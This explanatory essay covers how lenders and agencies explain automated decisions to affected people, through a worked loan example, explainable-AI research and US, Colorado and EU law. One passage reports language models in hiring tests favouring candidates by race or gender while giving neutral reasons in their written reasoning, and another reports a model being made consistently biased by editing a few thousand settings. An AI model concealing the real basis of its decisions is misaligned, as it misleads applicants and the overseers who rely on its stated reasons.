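# Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect

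## Who is affected, and what an explanation can do for them

Lenders, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. People who are turned down may want to know why, and the law in the United States and the European Union gives them some claim to an answer. An explanation of an automated decision is information about how it was reached or what would have changed it.

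The affected person is the person a decision is about. She neither built nor operates the system and usually has no technical training, so she depends on what the decision-maker tells her. The decision-maker is the organisation, such as a bank or a benefits agency, that makes the decision and owes her the explanation. An explanation might help her understand the decision. It might help her get a different one later by changing something about her situation, which researchers call recourse. Or it might help her contest the decision, which means showing that it was wrong so that the decision-maker reverses it without any change on her part. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether one explanation can do all three.

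### From credit notices to counterfactuals

In the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, the U.S. Congress entitled rejected credit applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the Senate's hope that these statements would teach applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient". An applicant might be told, for example, that they had changed jobs recently or already owed too much, rather than only that they fell below the creditor's standards.

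In Europe the debate developed around the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data-protection law. It obliges organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and legal scholars disagreed over whether this gives a person the right to an explanation of her own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that no binding right existed, noting that the Regulation mentions an explanation only once, in a recital, which is a non-binding part of the preamble. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the right now entitles a person to an account of how her data led to the result, full enough for her to check and contest it. It also reports that the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for certain high-risk systems.

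Wachter and colleagues also proposed that a decision-maker could tell the person which facts about her would have had to be different for the decision to change, rather than describe the inside of the model. In their example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Such a counterfactual explanation spares the decision-maker from disclosing the model and the applicant from having to follow it. Following it would be hard, since the networks of 2017 already had more than ten million parameters and human working memory holds around seven items. This proposal has lasted better than their reading of the GDPR. Counterfactual explanations have since become the standard approach in machine learning research to helping affected people, as Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

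### One refused loan

An invented loan application makes it easier to see what there is to explain. The lender uses a model, which for this purpose is a rule that turns information about an applicant into a number. Each item of information is a feature. The number is the score, and the lender treats it as a sign of how likely the applicant is to repay. This model has four features:

score = 10 + 2 × monthly income (in thousands of euros) − 0.1 × card utilisation (in percent) − credit applications in the past six months + 0.5 × years in the present job

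Card utilisation is the share of her credit-card limit that the applicant currently owes. The lender approves anyone who scores at or above the cut-off of 8.

The applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, uses 80 percent of her card limit, has applied for credit three times in six months and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 10 + 4.8 − 8 − 3 + 1 = 4.8, which is 3.2 points too low, so the lender refuses her. The table compares her with an average applicant.

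| Feature | Points per unit | Applicant | Average applicant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousands of euros) | +2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| Card utilisation (percent) | −0.1 | 80 | 40 | −4.0 |
| Credit applications, past six months | −1 | 3 | 1 | −2.0 |
| Years in present job | +0.5 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Score (including the starting 10 points) | | 4.8 | 13.5 | −8.7 |

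Real models usually have more features, and many cannot be written as a one-line formula. This model is useful because a reader can check any explanation of it by hand.

### What she might do with an explanation

Suppose first that she only wants to understand the refusal. Barocas and colleagues connect this aim with procedural justice, the idea that a person deserves to know which factors dominated a decision about her even if she can do nothing about them. An explanation can also help her decide what to do next. If she knows that she missed by a little, and mostly because of card debt, she can judge whether applying again is worth the trouble.

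She needs something more definite for recourse, which *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable features. The paper counts income as actionable, but not age or marital status. It points out that if she has no recourse, the lender will keep refusing her for as long as it uses the model. Huang and Grote report a broader moral argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that people can plan their lives only if the institutions around them work in a regular and understandable way, and if a bad outcome can be put right.

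A change also has to be manageable for the person who must make it. On a card with a limit of 5,000 euros, lowering utilisation from 80 to 48 percent means repaying 1,600 euros, two thirds of this applicant's monthly income. Someone with savings could repay that immediately. For this reason, Beretta (2026) argues in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* against using a single measure of effort for everyone, and treats effort as something each person has to judge for herself.

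Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contesting, which aims at a past one. They define contestability as providing information that gives a person grounds to demand that the decision-maker revoke its decision. On their account, the information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not prove the person's case. Suppose the lender's figure of 80 percent came from an out-of-date balance and the true figure on the day was 45 percent. The applicant's score should then have been 8.3, and the lender should have approved her without her having to repay anything or wait.

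The two aims also rest on different attitudes to the lender. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a person who seeks recourse as trusting that the decision was correct, in this case that she would have failed to repay, and a person who contests it as suspecting that it was wrong. If the lender wrongly refuses an applicant and advises her to pay down her credit card, and she does, she has made up for the lender's mistake herself and the lender has not corrected it.

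### The same refusal in four forms

American lenders commonly give reason codes, a short ranked list of the features that counted most against the applicant. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes sample refusal letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, and the one for credit scoring lists four reasons, including "Type of occupation" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". For the applicant in the example, the list would be card utilisation, recent credit applications, length of employment and income, in that order. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the notice rule, states that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The model in this example uses only four features, so the list includes all of them and she learns very little beyond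 their order.

A feature attribution is a number for each feature showing how far it moved the score up or down from a starting point, which somebody has to choose. If the starting point is the average applicant in the table, her attributions are −4 for utilisation, −2 for applications, −1.5 for the job and −1.2 for income. They add up to −8.7, the difference between her score of 4.8 and the average of 13.5. Attributions are simple to calculate for a formula like this one, because each is her value minus the average value, multiplied by the points per unit.

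However, the reasons can change with the starting point. The CFPB allows a lender to find them by comparing the applicant either with the average of all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Suppose that people who only just pass have, on average, an income of 2,000 euros, utilisation of 55 percent, one recent application and one year in the job, which gives a score of 8. Compared with them, she loses 2.5 points on utilisation and 2 on applications, but gains 0.8 on income and 0.5 on her job. Income and time in the job were two of her four reasons for refusal, and now they count in her favour. Both sets of numbers are correct for the same applicant and the same model.

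She also can't work out from the ranking what to do. Recent applications rank second, but even with none she would score 7.8 and the lender would still refuse her. Income ranks last when she is compared with the average applicant, yet an income of 4,000 euros would be enough by itself to get her approved. Barocas and colleagues attribute this to the purpose of the method, which is to identify where an applicant lags furthest behind other people, without considering the cut-off.

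A counterfactual explanation starts from the cut-off and describes how the person's features would have to differ for the decision to change, with every feature it does not mention staying the same. If her card utilisation had been 48 percent, the lender would have approved the loan, because the 32-point reduction would have added the 3.2 points her score lacked. Such an explanation is easy to follow. Huang and Grote cite psychological research in which children learn, at some point between the ages of five and twelve, to reason about how the past might have gone differently.

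The form's omissions are less obvious. Several counterfactuals are true of her at once. An income of 4,000 euros would have been enough, as would 8.4 years in the job, or utilisation of 58 percent with one fewer application. Whoever writes the letter decides which of these she reads. As Barocas and colleagues warn, she may also get good advice without learning what else counted heavily against her. If she pays her card down to 48 percent but applies for two other cards in the meantime, she will score 6, and she could not have foreseen this from the sentence about utilisation.

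The fourth form is a range: the lender would have approved the loan with utilisation at or below 48 percent. For this formula, the range takes the same arithmetic as the single figure, but an applicant given only the single figure has to guess whether 30 percent would also do. She can safely assume so only if the model is monotonic, meaning that a further move in the helpful direction never hurts. Barocas and colleagues count this among the unstated assumptions of such explanations. A lender's model might, for instance, mark down people who hardly use their cards. The range would then also have a lower limit, say 10 percent, and an applicant who had read only "48" and cleared her whole debt would fall below it.

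These comparisons mostly concern understanding and recourse. Wachter and colleagues also expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions, but Huang and Grote doubt this. In their example, an applicant called Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. For recourse he needs to know about the experience, which he can acquire, but to contest the decision he needs to know about race, which he cannot change and the employer should not have used. A procedure that reports the smallest change may give him only the experience. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes. For discrimination their argument is hard to fault, since the features that decision-makers are not allowed to use are mostly ones that people cannot change.

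The wording of an explanation greatly affects whether people can spot mistakes in their data. Wachter and colleagues' template starts with the fact the lender relied on, in their example an income of £30,000. A letter on that pattern would give the applicant both the 80 percent card utilisation in the lender's file and the 48 percent that would have been enough. If her card statement shows 45 percent, she has grounds to object. A reason code reading only "card utilisation" would not show her the 80 percent figure. Even the fuller letter covers only the feature it mentions. If the lender had recorded two years in her job instead of nine, that error alone would account for the refusal, but a letter about her credit card would not reveal it.

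## How their needs differ from those of engineers and auditors

An engineer at the lender could find that mistake without a letter, by comparing the two years in the applicant's file with the nine on her form. An auditor, who examines the system for a regulator or the lender's own risk department, could look for similar mistakes in thousands of files. The applicant has only what the lender sends her. Yet researchers in explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for explaining models, have seldom started from her position. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies which found that most work in the field relies on the researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

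### Three readers of one model

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, group the people who need explanations by what they know and what they want to achieve. Developers know the technology well but not the business that uses it. Bankers and doctors, who work with a model's output, know their own field but not the technology. Auditors know something of both, and customers and patients usually know little of either. For the loan example, the main differences are these:

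| | Engineer | Auditor | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to know | Where the model goes wrong, and why | Whether it treats groups fairly and meets the rules | Why the lender refused her, and what she can do |
| Looks at | The whole model, and odd cases that point to a fault | Many decisions together | One decision |
| Has access to | The model, its data and test results | Whatever the lender or the law allows | The letter and her own records |
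| Technical training | High | Medium | Usually none |
| Can respond by | Changing the model or its data | Demanding changes or reporting a breach | Changing her finances, objecting or applying elsewhere |
| Relation to whoever writes the explanation | Colleague, or the same person | Inspector, sometimes on the same payroll | Customer, whose interests may conflict with the lender's |

A single case may not reveal a pattern. The example model gives half a point for each year in the present job, so someone with ten years scores 4 points more than an otherwise identical applicant with two. An auditor who suspects that this works against young people would compare approval rates by age across thousands of applications, since no single refusal could settle the question. But averages can hide a serious error in one person's case. If one file in a thousand contains an out-of-date card balance, the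 model's accuracy hardly suffers, but that applicant may be refused a loan because of it.

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour. Dhar and colleagues recommend global explanations mainly for developers and auditors, and local ones for affected people and for those who decide individual cases. They compare six types of method and consider only counterfactual explanations a good fit for affected people.

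The gap in access is partly deliberate. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) describes proposals for layered transparency, in which individuals receive meaningful information about a decision while regulators and expert auditors see technical details such as source code. This protects trade secrets, and few applicants could use source code anyway. But it also makes applicants depend on the regulator for anything not in the letter they receive, and some scholars Nannini reviews doubt that regulators have enough expertise.

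Affected people also ask about things that engineers tend to leave out. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 24 people who had little or no experience of AI, among them job-seekers, job counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half of them considered a system for predicting which job-seekers in Austria would find work, and half considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. Each participant could question the researcher for half an hour before voting on whether to adopt the system. After fifteen minutes, they received a list of questions earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers.

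They asked many of their questions about training data and algorithms only after seeing this list. They also asked questions that were not on it, about what the system was for (18 questions), how it would fit into existing procedures (28), and how it would handle a particular case, sometimes their own (6). One job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal, which she could not have learned from reason codes or a counterfactual. The two groups shared some interests, since participants asked unprompted which features the employment system used and how it weighed them. Participants were voting on a system rather than reading their own refusals, so they probably asked more questions about its purpose and fewer about individual cases.

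### Whom the research has served

In the late 2010s, organisations mostly used the new explanation methods internally. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, and found that the main readers of explanations were the engineers who had built the model and wanted to check it before release. Of the eight uses the paper tabulates, five were for engineers and the other three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. One use involved counterfactual explanations of a model concerned with access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, but the readers were again engineers. The finding applies only to the newer methods, since American lenders were already sending out reason codes at the time.

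The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often contradicted what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidence in its data. Engineers look for such faults, but a lender would be unlikely to want to describe one in a letter to a customer. Organisations also found it hard to generate realistic counterfactuals and worried that some explanations would reveal private information from the training data. Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so customers of other firms were perhaps even less likely to see any.

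Academic researchers rarely tried their methods on the public either. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals. Researchers had tested between a fifth and a quarter of them with users (the survey gives both 21 percent and 25 out of 100), and had compared only seven with a rival method in user tests. Most of the user tests compared counterfactuals with no explanation. These generally found some benefit, but a lender cannot use such results to choose among the methods.

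Instead of running user tests, researchers relied on measures a computer can calculate, especially how close the counterfactual is to the person's actual situation. According to *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), this is still the usual practice. In its pilot study, 20 online workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64 percent of cases.

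A later count found a much lower share than Keane's. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm a study with people in only 128 of them, or 0.7 percent. That share is almost certainly too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not for "user study", a standard term in the field. They argue that the share would be only 7 percent even if they had missed nine studies out of ten. However, they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included a test with users. That is close to Keane's figure and seems a better guide to research that proposes new methods.

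Studies that test explanations on end users now often include lay people. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) reviewed 79 papers reporting such tests, of which 33 involved general or non-expert participants and 29 involved specialists such as radiologists and fraud analysts. But the lay participants were often students or paid online workers. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, 167 people recruited online were given an introduction that used a simplified credit dataset, then rated counterfactuals for qualities such as being understandable, plausible and satisfying. They had no loan at stake and no records of their own to check against the explanation. Ratings like these can show that an explanation reads well, but not that it would help someone get approved or spot an error.

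### What research on model internals produces

A neural network is a model made of many layers of simple calculations. A computer adjusts the settings of these calculations until the outputs fit the training data. For each input, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's output through these activations.

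The two main products of mechanistic interpretability are internal features and circuits. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines an internal feature as a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept people can recognise, and a circuit as a part of the network that carries out a recognisable procedure, such as copying. An internal feature is a pattern that researchers discover in the network and then name, unlike a feature in the loan example such as income, which is a fact about the applicant that she enters on a form.

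Researchers can investigate what a language model's activations do by transplanting them from one run to another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences about where the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are, which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the activations at one point in the network with those from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the answer changes to "Paris", the transplanted activations were enough to carry the information about the city.

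Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a neural network, and a researcher found an internal feature that becomes active for applicants who seem short of money and lowers their scores. The applicant would learn something about why she was refused, but not how far she would need to change the things she can change, such as how much she owes or how often she applies for credit. Anyone who can run the model can find that out by entering different figures until the score reaches 8, without looking inside the model. Knowing how the model works would not have been enough with the original formula either. The whole formula fits on one line, but she could not have worked out the 48 percent figure from it without the cut-off and her own data.

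Many lenders also have no neural network to examine. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that the leading models on credit benchmarks are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) notes that studying a network's internals takes specialist skills and direct access to the model, which many companies do not give. It argues that research on model internals should lead to decisions outside the field, and it lists five audiences who could make them: developers, deployment engineers, domain experts, end users, and policymakers and auditors. The end users are people who decide whether to trust or override a model's output. The list leaves out the people subject to the resulting decisions, and the paper treats recourse as a separate line of research. Dhar and colleagues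 likewise recommend circuits and internal features for developers only, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the whole approach is not yet a tool for complying with the law.

Hardly anyone has studied whether lay people can use such findings. Lincroft and colleagues built a tool that lets people without programming skills carry out transplants like the one above, and compared it with an existing tool that teaches how language models are built. The 61 participants had no background in AI. Those who used the new tool answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions correctly, against 8.7 for the others, but the difference was too uncertain to show which tool taught more. The questions covered how language models work in general, so even a clear success would not have shown whether people could apply this knowledge to a decision about themselves.

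### Whether she benefits indirectly

She might still benefit from what other people do with research on internals, as a patient benefits from a lab test that only the doctor can read. Some of the people Schmude and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of help. They asked for someone else's judgement instead of more information, and one wanted to know how the researcher would have voted.

The best evidence for an indirect benefit comes from hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. In simple tests, an instruction to avoid bias was enough to prevent it. When the tests included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top tenth of candidates, the models favoured Black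 and female candidates, with interview rates differing between groups by up to 12 percent. The models justified these decisions on neutral grounds in their written reasoning.

To remove the bias, the researchers averaged the activations for each group, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents race or gender, and moved every candidate's activations to the midpoint along it. The gap usually fell below 1 percent and never exceeded 2.5 percent. The method worked even where a model could infer race only from the candidate's college, a clue that remains when an employer deletes the names. But comparing matched CVs had exposed the bias, and the researchers looked inside the models to repair it. The repair helps later candidates, but a candidate whom the unrepaired model had rejected would get nothing from it unless the employer reviewed the old decisions.

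Inspecting a model's internals can also reveal differences that a comparison of outcomes misses. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave a language model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or White Americans. Approval rates were equal, but inside the network the difference between the paired applications grew from layer to layer. When they amplified this difference and added it back in the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all decisions in one direction but few in the other.

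This matters less to a rejected applicant than it may seem, because the researchers added at least five times the average difference, far more than a change of name produces. Without that addition, the model treated both groups alike. The result is more useful as a warning to auditors that a model that passes a fairness test may not stay fair. The researchers made the same model consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of its settings. They also tried and failed to trace the racial difference to particular internal features, so they could not have told an applicant, or the lender's engineers, which part of the model was responsible.

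She might also benefit from a check on whether the explanation she receives is true. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* notes that a lender's supervisor wants to know whether the stated reason actually produced the decision. Orgad and colleagues describe a way to test this. If an explanation attributes a decision to some part of the network, altering that part should change the output in the predicted way and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

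The test is hard to apply. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, researchers can divide the same activations into internal features in more than one way, so two competent auditors might give different reasons for the same refusal. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that the field has no accepted measure of whether an explanation reflects what the network computes.

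An auditor can check many statements about a decision without inspecting the model's internals. To check that utilisation of 48 percent would have been enough, the auditor can enter 48 and look at the score. Inspecting internals is more useful when the suspected cause is hard to vary on its own, as when a model infers an applicant's race from the way she writes. Even then, the applicant depends on the auditor to look and on the lender to reopen her case.

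## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

The explanation an applicant can demand from a lender depends on where she lives and how much of the decision the lender automated. The main American rule on credit refusals dates from the 1970s, and some states are now adding laws on automated decisions in general. In the European Union, she may be able to rely on the GDPR, a new directive on consumer credit and eventually the AI Act.

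| Rule | Who owes the explanation | What triggers it | What it must contain | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | A credit refusal | The specific principal reasons, or notice that she can ask for them | Apply again, or sue if the lender breaks the rule |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Any organisation that uses the system to help decide | A refusal or much worse terms that the system materially influenced | The decision, the system's part in it and her rights | Correct her data and ask for a human review |
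| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The decision-maker, or a credit agency whose score largely settles the matter | Her request, after a fully automated decision with serious effects | How the system used her data to reach the result | Ask for a person to step in, give her view and contest the decision |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (from 20 November 2026) | The lender | Her request, if the lender used automated processing to assess her | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Give her view and ask for a review |
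| EU AI Act, Article 86 (start date uncertain) | The organisation using a high-risk system | Her request, after a decision that she considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complain to a regulator under Article 85 |

### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must either give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request them. These requirements apply whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

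Under the regulation, a lender can't explain its decision just by referring to its internal standards or by saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. A letter to the applicant in the example that read only "you scored 4.8 and needed 8" would therefore break the rule, even though it would show her how far she fell short, which reason codes don't.

Accurate reasons are harder to give when a model combines hundreds of features. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, 2023-03, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a sample form. If a model refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. The CFPB withdrew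 both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, which still included them in June 2026.

The law still stands after the withdrawal, since the circulars told enforcement agencies how the CFPB read existing law. The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons to be ones the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant might not see how it relates to repaying a loan. Under the instructions for the sample forms, ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender used a different one. A lender with a complex model must therefore still give accurate reasons, but applicants can no longer point to a plain statement from the regulator that complexity is no excuse.

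Neither the Act nor the regulation requires the lender to reconsider. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the applicant the right to get a free copy and dispute errors in it. She could ask the credit bureau to correct an out-of-date card balance, but she would then have to apply again. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers employers and landlords who rely on such reports. The United States has no general federal law on explaining automated decisions.

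### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), concentrates on what organisations must tell people. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that it drops the earlier requirement for organisations to assess the impact of their systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company xAI delays it.

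The law covers lending, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output plays more than a trivial part and affects the outcome. A lender can't avoid the law just by having an employee sign each refusal. After a refusal, or an offer on much worse terms, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. It must also explain the person's rights and how to find out which system it used, who developed the system and where the data came from.

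The organisation's duty to give reasons is not express in the law itself but appears in the rules that the state's Attorney General must adopt by 1 January to implement it. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the principal reasons "with specificity" and draws on Regulation B. For instance, "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough, but a reference to internal policies is too vague.

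In other respects the draft requires more than the federal rule. If a score was a principal reason, the organisation must disclose it and identify the data behind it. In one sample, a tenant must pay a larger deposit because a system scored the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. If the system inferred something about the person, such as her socioeconomic status from her job history and location, the letter must say so. An organisation that can't accurately explain the principal reasons would break the draft rule, so the draft would turn the main point of the CFPB's withdrawn circular into state law.

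Two parts of the draft would also help a person work out what to change. The organisation must disclose any fact that led to an automatic refusal. In one sample letter, a home buyer learns that her income is above a grant programme's limit of $75,000. If the organisation refused because information was missing, it must say what it would need, such as five years of employment history. However, it doesn't have to accept the missing information until the person asks for a human review.

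Loan applicants would benefit less than other people. Under the August draft, a lender that sends the federal notice would have to add information about the system and the applicant's rights, but not Colorado's fuller account of the lender's reasons. The letter in the example could still explain the decision with four reason codes and omit the score of 4.8.

The applicant would gain more from what she could do next. She could ask for the data the lender used and have factual errors corrected, but she could not have the score corrected. She could also ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overturn the decision, who does not simply defer to the system. The lender must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If her card utilisation was 45 percent rather than 80, these rights would help her more than a better list of reasons, because the lender would have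 to reconsider its decision, not just consider her next application.

The Department's revised draft of 6 October presumes that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and the outcome agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to this and other parts of the draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw argues that a reviewer might have reached the same conclusion independently. That can happen, but the organisation can rebut the presumption with records made at the time, whereas an applicant would struggle to prove what a reviewer was thinking.

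Crenshaw also wants organisations to name only categories of data sources, not each source, and opposes giving people their scores on request because the scores could help outsiders reconstruct the model. The applicant has more to lose on the first point, because a letter that mentions "consumer reporting agencies" doesn't tell her which agency has the wrong balance.

Enforcement may be lenient at first. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and an organisation usually gets 60 days to fix a violation, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The Department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

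California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only businesses above certain thresholds and only systems that decide without real human involvement. People can find out how the system processed their information and what output it produced. With some exceptions, the business must also let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

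### When a score counts as a decision

In the EU, the right to an explanation under the GDPR depends on Article 22, which bars decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Article 22 allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

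The word "solely" is open to interpretation. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites guidelines by European data-protection authorities under which human involvement has to be more than "a token review". A decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if an employee approves every score without thinking about it. It may well fall outside Article 22 if the employee weighs the score against other evidence, but the applicant can't tell from a refusal letter which of these happened.

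Credit agencies raised a further difficulty, because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the loan. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors it used and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

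The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant could be left without an explanation from either company. The agency would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how the agency had worked out the score.

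The ruling clearly covers an agency whose score a lender compares with a fixed cut-off, as in the loan example. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a lender that treats the score as one of several considerations.

### The refused phone contract

The fullest account of what a decision-maker has to explain comes from an Austrian dispute over a mobile phone contract. The operator refused to give a woman, whom the court papers call CK, a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade-secret protection covered anything beyond what it had already told her.

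According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told CK only her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency gave her no further information, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city decided that the agency had already done enough, so she went to court again.

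The second court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The list also included other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency had applied the same rule to everyone.

The court wanted such a check because the information CK had received, including the score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet according to the assessment the phone company relied on, she could not afford ten euros a month. If the agency could give her and the phone company different accounts of her credit standing, a right to information might be useless unless she could verify what she received. The court referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2022.

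The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the first Austrian judgment in CK's favour. It found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and what result it produced. Wachter and colleagues had argued that no binding right existed, and the ruling settled that dispute. Even if the system is complex, the decision-maker must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. The person must be able to tell which of their data was used.

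Under paragraph 59, an organisation can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list alone would therefore not have been an adequate explanation, even though it contained more information than CK had ever received.

In paragraph 62 the Court suggested, as an alternative, that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, and "with card utilisation of 48 percent, we would have approved the loan" appears to fit the Court's description. But the Court did not require this form. It left the Austrian court to judge whether such an explanation would be clear enough in this case, and did not say how many features it should cover or who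 should choose them.

The Court justified the right mainly by the person's need to contest the decision. Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals work well for this purpose.

The ruling also dealt with the two contradictory results. If they differed because the agency had never given CK the profile it prepared for the phone company, she could obtain that profile through her general right to see her own data. The agency would also have to explain why the profile differed from the result it had sent her. A person also uses this general right, rather than the right to an explanation, to check the facts in her file. The loan applicant would need both rights. She would use the general right to see the 80 percent figure in the lender's records, and the right to an explanation to learn what the lender did with it.

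The Court rejected Dun & Bradstreet's position on trade secrets, as well as an Austrian law that generally denied access to information if it would expose a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see, so CK might still not see the formula. In Colorado, by contrast, an organisation can decide for itself to withhold a trade secret, as long as it tells the person that it has done so.

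### The newer European rules

The GDPR's explanation duty doesn't clearly cover a lender whose staff make the final decision after seriously considering a score. The new Consumer Credit Directive closes much of this gap for loans to consumers. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if the lender hasn't automated the whole decision.

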